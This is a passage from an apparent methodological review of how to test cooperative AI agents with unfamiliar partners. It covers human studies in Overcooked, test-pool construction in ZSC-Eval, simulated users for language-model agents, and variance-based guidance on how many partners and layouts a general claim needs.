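The evidence for the ratings is a little weaker than it sounds. The significant lead over E3T that Jha and colleagues report belongs to CEC-Finetune, the version with extra training in the test kitchen. Plain CEC was also ahead, but they don't give a significance test for that comparison. The answers to the seven questions were also closely related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far answers move together, was about 0.87), so they may largely reflect one general impression of each agent.

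Zhang and colleagues used a similar design to test CECP, which adds varied partners to CEC's varied kitchens. They assigned each of 73 people to one of the same two kitchens, where each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five agents, including CEC and FCP. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. In this study, the same method came first in cross-play, with human proxies and with people.

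The six agents did not include E3T, the only method that had previously outscored CEC with people. CECP also outscored CEC with people, but the two studies don't show whether CECP or E3T is better. Zhang and colleagues describe CECP's result as state of the art under their own evaluation protocol, which is accurate but easy to read as a broader claim.

They also checked whether CECP's ability to predict simulated partners' moves carried over to people, and it predicted people's movements better than chance. They could also estimate a partner's skill from CECP's internal state, using a classifier they had fitted on artificial partners. People whom the classifier placed in the most skilled group reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though skill group and reported experience matched only loosely. The result is modest, but it suggests that the simulated partners had something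 in common with real ones.

### What two kitchens and 200 steps leave out

Neither study had people play in Forced Coordination, where the players have to cooperate. In Counter Circuit, an agent can score well while barely cooperating with its human partner. The low collision rates and good ratings make this less likely for CEC and CECP, but they don't measure how often the players used each other's work.

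The studies also don't show how well CEC and CECP work with people in new kitchens, because both methods had trained on the wall layouts of these two kitchens. The tests in 100 generated kitchens used only artificial partners.

A game of 200 steps is half as long as those in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, and in the CECP study each person met each method only once. People had little time to learn an agent's habits. With more practice, they might learn to work around a rigid but efficient agent, which would favour a method like E3T, or they might get better at using an adaptive one. An agent that seems accommodating in a short first game might become tiresome if it never takes the initiative. Longer games and repeated sessions with the same agent could show which of these happens, and would be closer to how people would use a household robot.

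### One comparison with proxies and people

Ahmad and colleagues' 2026 study allows a more direct comparison because they tested their skill-learning method (PASD) and an older method (HiPT) with both a cloned proxy and people in all five kitchens. They recruited 25 people online and kept the 19 who completed the sessions with both agents.

| Layout | Proxy: HiPT → PASD | Gain | People: HiPT → PASD | Gain |
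|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 → 150 | 57 | 80 → 118 | 38 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 → 112 | 46 | 136 → 198 | 62 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 → 106 | 28 | 46 → 60 | 14 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 → 44 | 9 | 40 → 62 | 22 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 → 44 | 19 | 20 → 35 | 15 |

PASD outscores HiPT in every kitchen with both kinds of partner, by a mean of 32 points with the proxy and 30 with people. But the proxy poorly predicts the gain in individual kitchens. With people, the gain halves in Coordination Ring and more than doubles in Counter Circuit. Raw scores carry over even less well. HiPT scored twice as high with people as with the proxy in Asymmetric Advantages, but much lower with people in Coordination Ring.

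This would be encouraging evidence that proxies can at least rank methods correctly, but the human data have problems. Ahmad and colleagues say that PASD improved scores with people by 22 to 47 percent, but the figures in their table work out to 30 to 75 percent. If scores come only from soups worth 20 points each, an average of 118.18 in Cramped Room can't come from 19 games. It can come from 11, so perhaps not everyone played in every kitchen. The averages with people also match those that the same group reported for a different method and a different number of participants. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the comparison is more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as evidence that proxies rank methods correctly.

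### Language models that play the user

Researchers who test language-model assistants face the same problem, and many now have a second language model play the user. In τ-bench, for example, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. A simulated customer writes the messages, and a program checks whether the final database entries are correct.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators and reached 77.8 percent with the most favourable ones, where its failure rate was about two-fifths lower than with people.

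The simulators were too easy to work with. They gave full details at the start, stayed polite and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. A test with these simulators might therefore barely show an improvement in how an agent handles vague or impatient customers. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate users or people than it did with humans. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

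*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that the same agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. If a new agent and an old one were tested with different simulators, the new agent's lead of a few points could therefore come from the simulators. Simulated customers overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so they could make an improvement that mostly helps with hard tasks look smaller than it is. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

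These errors affect the success rate, but the ranking of agents may still hold. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), the benchmark *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, at least in maths tutoring and document writing. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison can't test this because it covers only one agent. To find out whether a gain carries over, researchers would need to test at least two agents, each with both people and simulators.

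Simulators are less reliable when they also rate the conversation. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were higher than people's by 55 percent of the scale's range, and it slightly underrated how often the agent completed the task. The automatic database check also disagreed with people, who considered the task successful in 71 percent of the conversations it failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it passed. Both can be wrong, since a customer may leave happy without noticing a wrong booking, and later audits found errors in some τ-bench tasks. But the disagreement resembles the one between soup scores and ratings in the CEC study.

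More capable models aren't reliably better simulated users, and telling a model what people are like doesn't reliably help either. In a small trial with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a prompt for GPT-5-mini. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. In their main results, GPT-4o's writing style was among the least human, yet success rates with it as the simulated user were among the closest to those with people across easy and hard tasks. As in the Hanabi challenge, a partner that sounds or acts like a person doesn't necessarily give the same test results as a person, so researchers have to check the two separately.

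Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking of agents changes. The smaller set should include both easier and harder tasks. Jha and colleagues chose the two hardest kitchens, which was a sensible use of a limited budget but provides little evidence about whether simulated rankings also hold in easier ones.

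## How should held-out partners be chosen?

Most comparisons between training methods will keep using artificial partners, even if researchers later confirm the main results with people. Any partner the tested agent never trained with counts as held out, from a near-copy of a training partner to a person, so readers can't infer much from a good score just because the partners were "unseen".

### How far is the partner from training?

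Researchers can order test partners by what separates them from the partners in training:

| What is new about the partner | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Agents from separate runs of the same code work together |
| Skill level | The agent also copes with weaker or stronger players of a familiar kind |
| Implementation | Teams that write their own code for the same method can pair their agents |
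| Algorithm | The agent can work with agents whose designers chose another method |
| Human proxy | The agent fits the habits in one set of recorded games |
| Person | The agent works with people like the participants |

Kang and colleagues report separate scores for five kinds of partner: copies, new seeds, other algorithms, a human proxy and people. Readers can then see where a gain shrinks, which a single average over all partners would hide.

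The partners are ordered by distance from training, not by difficulty. In Strouse and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained only with fully trained partners did far worse with untrained agents than with a human proxy. An agent that does well with a proxy therefore still needs to be tested with weak partners.

Agents can also perform much worse when their partners were trained with a different algorithm. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, found that Off-Belief Learning agents play Hanabi well with one another but badly with agents from ordinary self-play algorithms, and that they need millions of further interactions to adapt. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) uses training partners with simulated limits on perception and movement, based on human physiology. In its preliminary results,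 agents trained with these partners performed no worse when the procedure for generating partners changed, while agents from population-based training and FCP did worse. A planned study will test whether this ranking also holds with human partners.

### Is a new seed enough?

A test with new seeds only requires researchers to rerun their own code. It could miss problems that appear when separate teams write the code, but Wolski and colleagues found no sign of this when they varied the implementation of Other-Play in Yokai. Half of the 176 policies they trained came from 11 implementations they dropped, whose agents averaged less than 5 points even with their training partners. For the other 11 implementations, the average score was 4.89 within implementations (95 percent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across them (4.75 to 4.94). If we treat the two estimates as independent, the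 true gap could still be about 0.3 points, or 7 percent of the score. For this algorithm in this game, that gap is small enough to make testing with new seeds a reasonable substitute for testing with separate implementations.

They didn't vary the set of symmetries that Other-Play shuffles, and independent teams could easily disagree about which to include. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' agents scored more than twice as high in cross-play when the symmetries included board rotations as well as colours, but nobody seems to have paired agents from one version with agents from the other.

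The result also applies only to competent implementations. The rule for excluding the others used self-play scores, so it didn't directly select agents that cooperate well with strangers. But it excluded half of the implementations, and a team that followed the published description of Other-Play could end up with one like them.

A seed-only test can also be too easy, because all runs of a method may learn the same habits. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* analyses an idealized case in which all runs arrive at the same policy. Good cross-play scores then show that the method reliably settles on one way to play, but a partner not trained with that method may play differently.

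Something similar seems to happen in practice. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared populations trained with MEP, a variant of FCP that gives the training partners a bonus for variety. The populations differed in seed, settings and network design, but their agents behaved much alike. A researcher who trains with one such population and tests with another is mostly testing on behaviour already seen in training.

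### Partners should be strong and different

Nekoei and colleagues propose two requirements for a pool of Hanabi test partners. Each partner should be able to score well with somebody, and the partners should score badly with one another. They measure these as

strength = the average of Cⱼ / 25

diversity = 1 − (the average score when two different partners play together) / 25

where Cⱼ is the highest score that partner j can reach, which they allow researchers to approximate by its self-play score. The twelve self-play agents that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with one another, so as a test pool they would have a strength of 0.96 and a diversity of 0.90. The Off-Belief Learning agents that scored 20.52 and 20.41 in three-player games would have a strength of 0.82 but a diversity of only 0.18. A hundred of those would test little more than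 one does.

High diversity on this measure doesn't prove that the partners follow different conventions. The Overcooked experiments with state augmentation showed that two agents can also fail together because each gets stuck in unfamiliar situations, so a pool of fragile agents would look diverse.

The choice of partner pool can change which method looks better. Nekoei and colleagues tested agents with three pools of differing diversity. The Off-Belief Learning agent began far behind the other methods with two of the pools, but it began level with a basic self-play method when tested with the most diverse pool.

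### How ZSC-Eval builds a test pool

ZSC-Eval is a toolkit that produces test partners without human data. Wang and colleagues start from the assumption that a reward function can describe what any partner wants. They list events that can happen in a kitchen, such as taking an onion, putting an ingredient in the pot or delivering a soup, and give each candidate partner its own reward:

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

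Here r is the normal game reward, φⱼ is 1 if event j has just happened and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight of that event. For example, one candidate might gain 10 extra points whenever it takes an onion and lose 20 whenever it delivers a soup. At most three weights can be nonzero, which rules out very odd partners, and the game reward is kept to discourage sabotage.

Each candidate trains together with a second agent that receives only the normal reward. The second agent thereby learns to get as many soups as it can out of that particular partner. It approximates the best response, which for a partner P in kitchen M is

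BR(P) = the agent A with the highest S(A, P, M)

Wang and colleagues produced up to 194 candidates per kitchen. They removed those that couldn't deliver a soup even with their best response.

The remaining candidates include many near-duplicates, so the next step is to select a varied subset. Wang and colleagues compare the best responses to the partners instead of the partners themselves, because partners that behave differently can require the same response. For example, one partner might refuse to deliver soup and another might refuse to fetch dishes, but the tested agent has to take over the serving in both cases.

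They describe each best response by a list θ of how often each event happens in a game. For a set of partners, they build a table K whose entry in row i and column j is

Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

where the dot means multiplying matching counts and adding up the results. The set's best-response diversity is the determinant of K. With only two partners and two kinds of event, if the counts are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is (ad − bc)². It is zero if the two lists are proportional and grows as they point in different directions.

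Suppose we count onions put in the pot and soups delivered. The best response to a partner that never delivers soup has counts (0, 10). The best response to a second partner, which never fetches dishes, has (3, 10), and the best response to a third, which never touches onions, has (30, 0). The first two partners have a diversity of 900 as a pair, but pairing either of them with the third gives 90,000. A small pool should therefore contain the third partner and only one of the first two.

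There are too many subsets to check every one, so the program repeatedly draws subsets at random, favoring those with a large determinant, and keeps the best one. It then adds an earlier checkpoint of each selected partner, from the point in training when the partner's best response earned about half as much with it. The final pools contain 20 or 30 partners.

To score an agent, Wang and colleagues divide its result with each partner by the best response's result with that partner:

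best-response proximity = S(A, P, M) / S(BR(P), P, M)

Suppose an agent scores 60 points with each of two partners, but the most it could score is 80 with the first and 240 with the second. Its proximities are 0.75 and 0.25, so it falls much further short of what is possible with the more capable partner, which the raw scores don't show. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, uses the same kind of ratio because a low score may only mean that the partner is weak.

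The final figure is the interquartile mean, the average after dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes it less sensitive to a few extreme results, but an agent that fails completely with four of 20 partners could still get a perfect score. For a household robot, those four failures may be the most important results in the test, so researchers should also report the worst results.

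Event counts also miss some conventions because they record how much a player moves but not in which direction. In Coordination Ring, the best responses to a clockwise walker and an anticlockwise walker could have identical counts, so a pool with high best-response diversity might contain only clockwise walkers. *ConventionPlay* (2026) avoids this problem by listing a task's known conventions and building a test population that covers them evenly, independently of any training population. This method works only when researchers already know the conventions.

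### Does ZSC-Eval agree with people?

Wang and colleagues compared rankings of five methods (self-play, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE) in two kitchens. HSP trains with partners that have hidden preferences, and COLE keeps adding partners to its pool during training. The human ranking comes from a study with 145 valid participants.

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between method i's two ranks and n is the number of methods, it equals

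1 − 6 × (the sum of dᵢ²) / (n(n² − 1))

The value is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. These are the correlations with the human ranking:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Five methods are too few to prove much, although the results look excellent for ZSC-Eval. Of the 120 ways to order five methods, five reach 0.90 or better: the identical order and the four that swap two adjacent methods. A random ranking would do at least as well as ZSC-Eval did in Coordination Ring about 4 percent of the time.

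Even that overstates how hard the task was, because self-play came last with people and with every kind of test partner, including other self-play agents. If we take its last place for granted, 24 orders of the other four methods remain, and four of those, or 17 percent, reach 0.90. The probability of an exact match by chance, as in Counter Circuit, is one in 24. Success in both kitchens is better evidence than success in one, but the two tests aren't independent because they use the same methods.

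A random ranking is also a weak baseline. Researchers who already have a human proxy need to know whether ZSC-Eval predicts human results better than the proxy does. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval and the proxy gave the same ranking. In Counter Circuit, the only difference was that the proxy ranked MEP first and HSP third, while ZSC-Eval and people ranked HSP first and MEP third. That swap is the only evidence that ZSC-Eval predicts human rankings better.

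Comparing more methods would help a great deal. Each participant played with seven agents per kitchen, but the published comparison covers five methods. With seven methods, only 17 of the 5,040 possible orders, or about one in 300, would reach 0.90.

Wang and colleagues also used the toolkit in a football game in which three players attack one defender and a goalkeeper. They report a ranking similar to the one in Overcooked. Self-play was again clearly last, with a proximity of 0.20, and E3T was second to last at 0.66. The other five methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81 with overlapping confidence intervals, so their order means little.

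### How the selection can mislead

Dropping weak partners is sometimes necessary, because a partner that no agent can score with can't separate good agents from bad ones and would make the proximity formula divide by zero. But the filter should depend on the partner's score with its best response, as in ZSC-Eval, not on its score with a copy of itself. *PopGen* (2026) tests agents with four hand-written Overcooked partners, one of which only fetches onions and fills the pot. Two copies of it would never serve a soup, but a teammate who does the serving could score well with it. Filtering by self-play score would remove specialists like this one, which test whether an agent can take on the missing job.

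A filter can also remove too many beginners, and results with experts alone only partly predict how an agent will do with people. Reporting results by skill level is safer. When Wang and colleagues split their partners at the median self-play score, current methods came closer to the best response with the weaker half than with the stronger half, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

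Choosing partners after seeing the results is far worse. Suppose two methods have the same average score across a large range of partners, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across partners. A researcher who tests 24 partners and keeps the 12 most favourable to the new method would report a lead of about 15 points. This can happen unintentionally if the researcher decides, after a disappointing result, that some of the partners were unrealistic and excludes them.

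Choosing partners by best-response diversity gives some protection against bias because it doesn't use the tested agents' scores. Researchers still have to pick the list of events, the number of partners and the random draws for the search, but they can do so and publish the resulting list of partners before testing any agent.

A test pool may also happen to favour one method. HSP builds its training partners with rewards for events, much as ZSC-Eval builds its test partners. HSP ranked first in 48 percent of Wang and colleagues' comparisons across kitchens and population sizes, ahead of MEP with 30 percent. Part of that lead may come from having trained with similar partners, although people also ranked HSP first in Counter Circuit.

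Cross-play between competing methods has the same problem in a more obvious form. If the pool includes agents from every method, each method is tested with some partners that were trained the same way. Excluding those partners means that each method faces a different set. A fixed pool from outside the competing methods is fairer, and including several kinds of partner reduces the risk that a single procedure decides the ranking. *JaxAHT* supplies a standard set for each game with hand-written partners, partners from four training algorithms and partners derived from human play. One of those algorithms is CoMeDi, so a new CoMeDi agent would still have a small advantage. Developers can also tune their agents to any public set, which is why Dizdarević and colleagues keep their Hanabi proxies on a private server.

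### A test pool from October 2026

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents PIP, a method for players who can see only the area around them. PIP trains an agent to estimate where a hidden partner is and what the partner will do next. The main test is Burrito-PO, a cooking game in which each player sees a 7 × 7 window.

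Each of four layouts has 24 candidate partners. Nine behaviours, such as washing plates, chopping ingredients and taking rice, form three groups of three. Each candidate either likes or dislikes each of the three behaviours in one group, which gives 2³ = 8 candidates per group. The 60 candidates for a version of Overcooked's Counter Circuit with tomatoes and a limited view were drawn using ZSC-Eval's list of events.

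In both games they then selected 12 partners by best-response diversity, after dividing each event count by the highest count among the candidates so that frequent events wouldn't dominate. With 24 candidates, a computer could check all 2.7 million possible sets of 12. With 60 candidates there are 1.4 trillion sets, so a practical search may find a good set rather than the best one, and another search could return different partners.

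Yang and colleagues froze the partners and kept all candidates and their reward weights out of the tested agents' training. Every agent played ten games with each of the 12 partners, five from each starting position, for a total of 120. These are the average rewards for PIP and the two strongest older methods:

| Layout | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 163 | 166 | 249 |
| Hallway | 58 | 62 | 78 |
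| Forced Coordination | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Ring | 49 | 77 | 126 |

Every method was tested with the same partners, and none trains with partners built from such preferences, so the overlap that may have helped HSP is absent here. PIP's lead is large in Open and Ring. In Forced Coordination, its standard error is 9 points and another older method scored 24, so that result doesn't show which method is better.

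All 12 partners come from one procedure, which limits their variety. No candidate has preferences from two groups, so the agents were never paired with someone who avoids both washing plates and chopping, though a person could easily dislike both. Yang and colleagues also chose some training settings by grid search. Such a search should use partners other than the final 12, because otherwise the selection effect returns.

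They report raw rewards, although they note that the partners differ a lot in skill. The average therefore depends most on partners with whom high rewards are possible. They had already trained a best response to every candidate, so they could have reported proximity as well.

As a check, 66 people played one game with each of GAMMA, GOAT and PIP without knowing which was which. PIP again earned the most, 476 points compared with 370 for GOAT and 356 for GAMMA, and 48 of the 66 people preferred it. The methods ranked in the same order as they did on average over the four layouts with artificial partners, but the order of three methods would match by chance one time in six. PIP's lead over GOAT was smaller with people, 29 percent compared with 48 percent with artificial partners, although the two tests weren't set up alike.

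## How many partners and layouts does a general claim need?

In Yang and colleagues' cooking game, PIP's lead over the older method GOAT was 83 points in the Open layout but only 6 in Forced Coordination. When a lead varies this much, its average over four layouts is a poor predictor of the lead in a fifth. The more the gain varies across layouts and partners, the more of each researchers need to test to support a general claim.

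### Every agent, every partner, every layout

The most informative test is a crossed design, in which every tested agent plays with every held-out partner in every held-out layout. To compare methods A and B, researchers train several agents with each method from different seeds, number them, and compute a gain for each combination:

gᵢⱼₖ = S(Aᵢ, Pⱼ, Mₖ) − S(Bᵢ, Pⱼ, Mₖ)

Here i identifies the agent, j the partner and k the layout. The agents trained separately, so it doesn't matter which A agent shares a number with which B agent.

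Both methods are tested with the same partners and layouts, so any difficulty they share cancels out of the gain. If a cramped kitchen lowers both scores by 60 points, the gain stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of leaderboards for language-model agents, makes the same point about rankings, which don't change when a condition shifts every model's score equally. A gain is uncertain only to the extent that some partners and layouts suit one method better than the other.

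Testing every partner in every kitchen is difficult in Overcooked because a partner trained in a single kitchen can't play in the others. Researchers can instead use people, hand-written partners, or partners trained across many kitchens. They can also train the same type of partner, such as one that never delivers soup, separately in each kitchen.

### An example with five layouts

Suppose researchers test two methods in five layouts and find a mean gain of 20 points, with a standard deviation of 40 across layouts. For simplicity, assume they used enough agents, partners and games to know the gain in each layout exactly. The standard error of the mean is then 40/√5, or about 18 points. Because five layouts give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, a 95 percent interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. The interval for the average gain over all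 layouts therefore runs from about −30 to 70 points.

With 100 layouts and the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error is 4 points and the interval is ±8, or 12 to 28. Playing more games in the original five layouts would leave the interval at ±50, because the researchers already know the gain in those five.

With these numbers, the interval excludes zero with 18 or more layouts. But a study with 18 layouts would miss a true gain of 20 points almost half the time, because the measured gain is often lower than the true one. Researchers need 34 layouts for an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain.

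A standard deviation of 40 points across layouts is realistic for one method's lead over another. For PIP's lead over GOAT, it is 35 across the four layouts. In Kang and colleagues' cross-play results, it is 43 for FCP's lead over self-play and 59 for SBC's lead over FCP. SBC leads FCP by an average of 65 points in those four layouts, but if we treat them as a random sample, the 95 percent interval runs from −29 to 159. FCP's lead over self-play is more certain, with an interval from 24 to 161.

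### Splitting the variance

In a real test, the researchers don't know the gain in each layout exactly. The gain in a single game differs from the overall average because of the seed, the partner, the layout, their combinations, and luck in that game. The combinations, or interactions, cover cases such as a clumsy partner who hurts method B only in narrow kitchens. Write V for the variance that each source contributes and n for the number of seeds (s), partners (p), layouts (l) and games per combination (e). The standard error (SE) of the mean gain is then given by

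SE² = V(s)/nₛ + V(p)/nₚ + V(l)/nₗ + V(sp)/(nₛnₚ) + V(sl)/(nₛnₗ) + V(pl)/(nₚnₗ) + V(spl)/(nₛnₚnₗ) + V(e)/(nₛnₚnₗnₑ)

Playing more games reduces only the last term. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies a crossed model of this kind to single agents in generated grid worlds and notes that variation between seeds, between maps and between repeated evaluations each needs its own remedy.

To extend the example, let the standard deviation be 40 points for layouts, 20 for partners, 20 for partner–layout combinations, 10 for each part that involves the seed, and 60 for luck in a single game. Different test designs then give these standard errors:

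| Seeds | Partners | Layouts | Games per combination | Games per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 2,500 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 125,000 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 1 | 2,500 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 1 | 20,000 | 6.9 |

Spreading 2,500 games over 100 layouts instead of five nearly halves the standard error, while playing 50 times as many games in the same five layouts barely changes it. But with only five seeds and five partners, the standard error would be at least about 10 points even with unlimited layouts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same limit in benchmarks where language models grade the answers. If the graders disagree about which system is better, only adding graders helps, however many questions the benchmark has.

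Researchers can estimate the variances from a pilot study by analysis of variance. Suppose the average gains in the pilot's layouts have a variance of 1,700. If seeds, partners and games account for 100 of that, layouts account for the remaining 1,600. This subtraction can give a negative estimate. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which estimates variances this way for a different kind of test, sets negative estimates to zero and reports them. It treats a negative estimate as a sign that the design can't separate that source of variance from noise, not as proof that the source has no effect.

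A small pilot can indicate whether to add layouts or partners first, but its estimates are too rough to determine exactly how many are needed. If the standard deviation across five layouts is 40, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 115. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed the sources of variance in results from five language models, four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model). About 59 percent of the random variance came from models doing better on some benchmarks than on others. But the estimate of how reliably the test separates the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88.

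### Which layouts does the interval cover?

These intervals are valid only if the test layouts are a random sample from the range the claim covers. You et al. trained in thousands of layouts, but the relevant sample size is the five they tested in, which they selected by difficulty rather than at random.

Jha and colleagues tested in a random sample of 100 kitchens, but their generator uses only five wall plans. The sample size is therefore 100 for a claim about new arrangements of objects within those plans, but closer to five for a claim about new rooms. Suppose the gain varies with a standard deviation of 30 points between wall plans and 26 between kitchens with the same plan, for a combined standard deviation of about 40. The standard error for new rooms is then √(30²/5 + 26²/100), or 14 points, and the interval is ±38 instead of ±8. The dispute between CEC and OGC is largely about which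 of these claims the results support.

Nobody has a list of all possible kitchens to sample from, but researchers can publish the generator or the rules they used, so readers can judge how much the test layouts resemble the ones they care about.

### Choosing test layouts

Every test layout should be solvable. Both methods score zero on an unsolvable layout, so it shows no difference between them. If a quarter of the test layouts were unsolvable, as among Ruhdorfer and colleagues' random training layouts, an average gain of 20 points on the solvable ones would fall to 15 across the whole test set.

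Checking that the players can reach every object doesn't guarantee that they have time to make soup. A stricter check is to have a planning program, or an agent trained in the kitchen being tested, deliver at least one soup within the time limit. Ruhdorfer and colleagues count a game as solved only if the pair delivers at least two soups, to distinguish purposeful play from random actions. The agent used for the check shouldn't be trained with either of the methods being compared, because the check would then favour kitchens that suit that method.

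A claim about cooperation should also be tested on layouts that require cooperation, such as Forced Coordination. Researchers can measure how much a layout requires it by comparing the best score of a pair with the best score of one player whose partner stands still. If one player can earn 180 points alone and a pair can earn 200, a gain of 30 points can't come entirely from better cooperation.

The kitchen layouts should differ in what they require of the players. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* picks each test layout for a particular pattern, such as staying out of each other's way or passing onions over the counter. With only one layout per pattern, we can't tell whether a gain depends on the pattern or on that layout. Testing twenty layouts for each of five patterns would separate the two. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' agents did worst in layouts with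 narrow corridors or long distances between objects, so a test set without such layouts would have missed their main weakness.

Finally, at least some test layouts should come from a different process than the training layouts. Following Whiteson and colleagues, Gorsane and colleagues recommend tuning methods on one sample of environments and testing them on another from the same set. This catches agents that have memorized individual layouts, but not methods that rely on a pattern shared by all the generator's layouts. For example, Jha and colleagues' generator puts two of every object in each kitchen. Testing on kitchens from a second generator or from human designers would expose agents that depend on this pattern, and researchers should report those results separately.

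Ruhdorfer and colleagues use mirrored and rotated copies of a kitchen to test invariance, or whether an agent plays equally well in every orientation. A square kitchen has up to eight versions, including the original. If two methods are both perfectly invariant, the gain of one over the other is identical in all eight, and a researcher who counted them as separate layouts would calculate a standard error of zero after testing only one kitchen. For a claim about how widely a gain holds across layouts, researchers should average the results from all versions of a kitchen and count them as one layout.

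### Pairings that share an agent

In cross-play, the tested agents are paired with one another. Ten agents trained by the same method form 45 pairs, and each agent is in nine of them. If one agent is weak, nine scores drop together, so the 45 scores contain much less information than 45 independent experiments would.

Researchers commonly average all pairings and calculate the standard error as if the scores were independent. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, by Forkel and co-authors, explains that the average is unbiased but the standard error isn't. Their alternative for a two-player game is to train 2m agents and divide them into m pairs, so that each agent plays with only one other. Each pair plays in both seating orders, and xⱼ is the average score of pair j. The estimates are

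mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ)/m

SE = √(the sum of (xⱼ − mean)² / (m(m − 1)))

Suppose each agent raises or lowers all its scores by an amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each pairing adds its own variation of the same size. With ten agents, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, but the true value is 6.5. If the researchers use only five pairs that share no agents, the standard error rises to 7.7, and the formula estimates it correctly. They could instead average all 45 pairings and calculate the standard error from a model with a term for each agent, as in the crossed design.

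Forkel and co-authors used the common formula for their main table of Hanabi results, partly to match earlier studies and partly because training takes a lot of compute. Their two-player record of 24.45 points is 0.15 above the previous one, with a reported standard error of 0.02. The lead may well be real, since it is several times the reported error. But the record comes from four training runs, which form only two separate pairs, so the true error is probably larger.

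Wolski and colleagues used the new estimator to compare Other-Play implementations. In one implementation, three of the eight agents were noticeably weak. On average, 64 percent of pairings include at least one weak agent under either scheme, so the common scheme does not give these three the disproportionate number of pairings that Wolski and colleagues say it would. The problem with the common formula is that it treats 18 poor results out of 28 as separate pieces of evidence, although all of them trace back to three training runs.

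### What existing protocols cover

Gorsane and colleagues found that a third of the papers they surveyed gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Their protocol for cooperative reinforcement learning, published in 2022, sets these defaults:

- Researchers train each method ten times, with the same tuning budget for every method.
- They play 32 test games after every 10,000 training steps, and 320 with the best version found in training.
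- They rescale the scores in each task so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1.
- They summarize each environment by the interquartile mean with a 95 percent bootstrap interval, which they obtain by repeatedly resampling the results.
- They publish a table with the results for every task, along with the raw data and code.

Following this protocol would improve most studies in this field, many of which use five or fewer runs. But it is designed for teams that train together, so it doesn't specify how many unfamiliar partners to test. The bootstrap method it recommends normally resamples the training runs within each task and keeps the list of tasks fixed. The resulting interval therefore shows how much the result might change if someone repeated the training in the same kitchens. It can be very narrow even with only five kitchens, and it doesn't show how much the result might change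 in a new one.

Two other defaults need adjusting for tests of transfer. Choosing the best version of an agent by its test scores lets the test influence the agent, so researchers should choose it using partners and layouts that aren't in the final test. Rescaling scores makes the gain depend on which other methods are in the study. If three methods score 80, 100 and 120 points, the gap between the top two is 0.5 on the new scale. Adding a fourth method that scores zero reduces the gap to 0.17, although neither agent has changed.

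*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares training runs to laboratory rats, which vary even within a species, and warns against judging a method by one run. It also advises caution about dropping outliers. Animal researchers can sometimes exclude rats with a gene known to impair performance on the task, but reinforcement learning researchers seldom have such a reason to exclude a run. Failed runs are part of the performance that a user of the method can expect.

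### Reporting the worst results

An ordinary mean and an interquartile mean can both hide a partner with whom the agent never serves a soup. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a study of agents that learn new tasks within minutes, reports the median score alongside the 20th percentile, which an agent exceeds in 80 percent of the test tasks. A study of cooperation could report the 20th percentile across combinations of partner and layout.

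The paper should also include a table of raw scores and gains, with a row for each partner and a column for each layout. Low values across a row suggest a difficult partner, low values down a column suggest a difficult layout, and a single low cell suggests a bad combination. A full table for 20 partners and 100 layouts belongs in a data file, but the paper can show averages by type of partner and type of layout.

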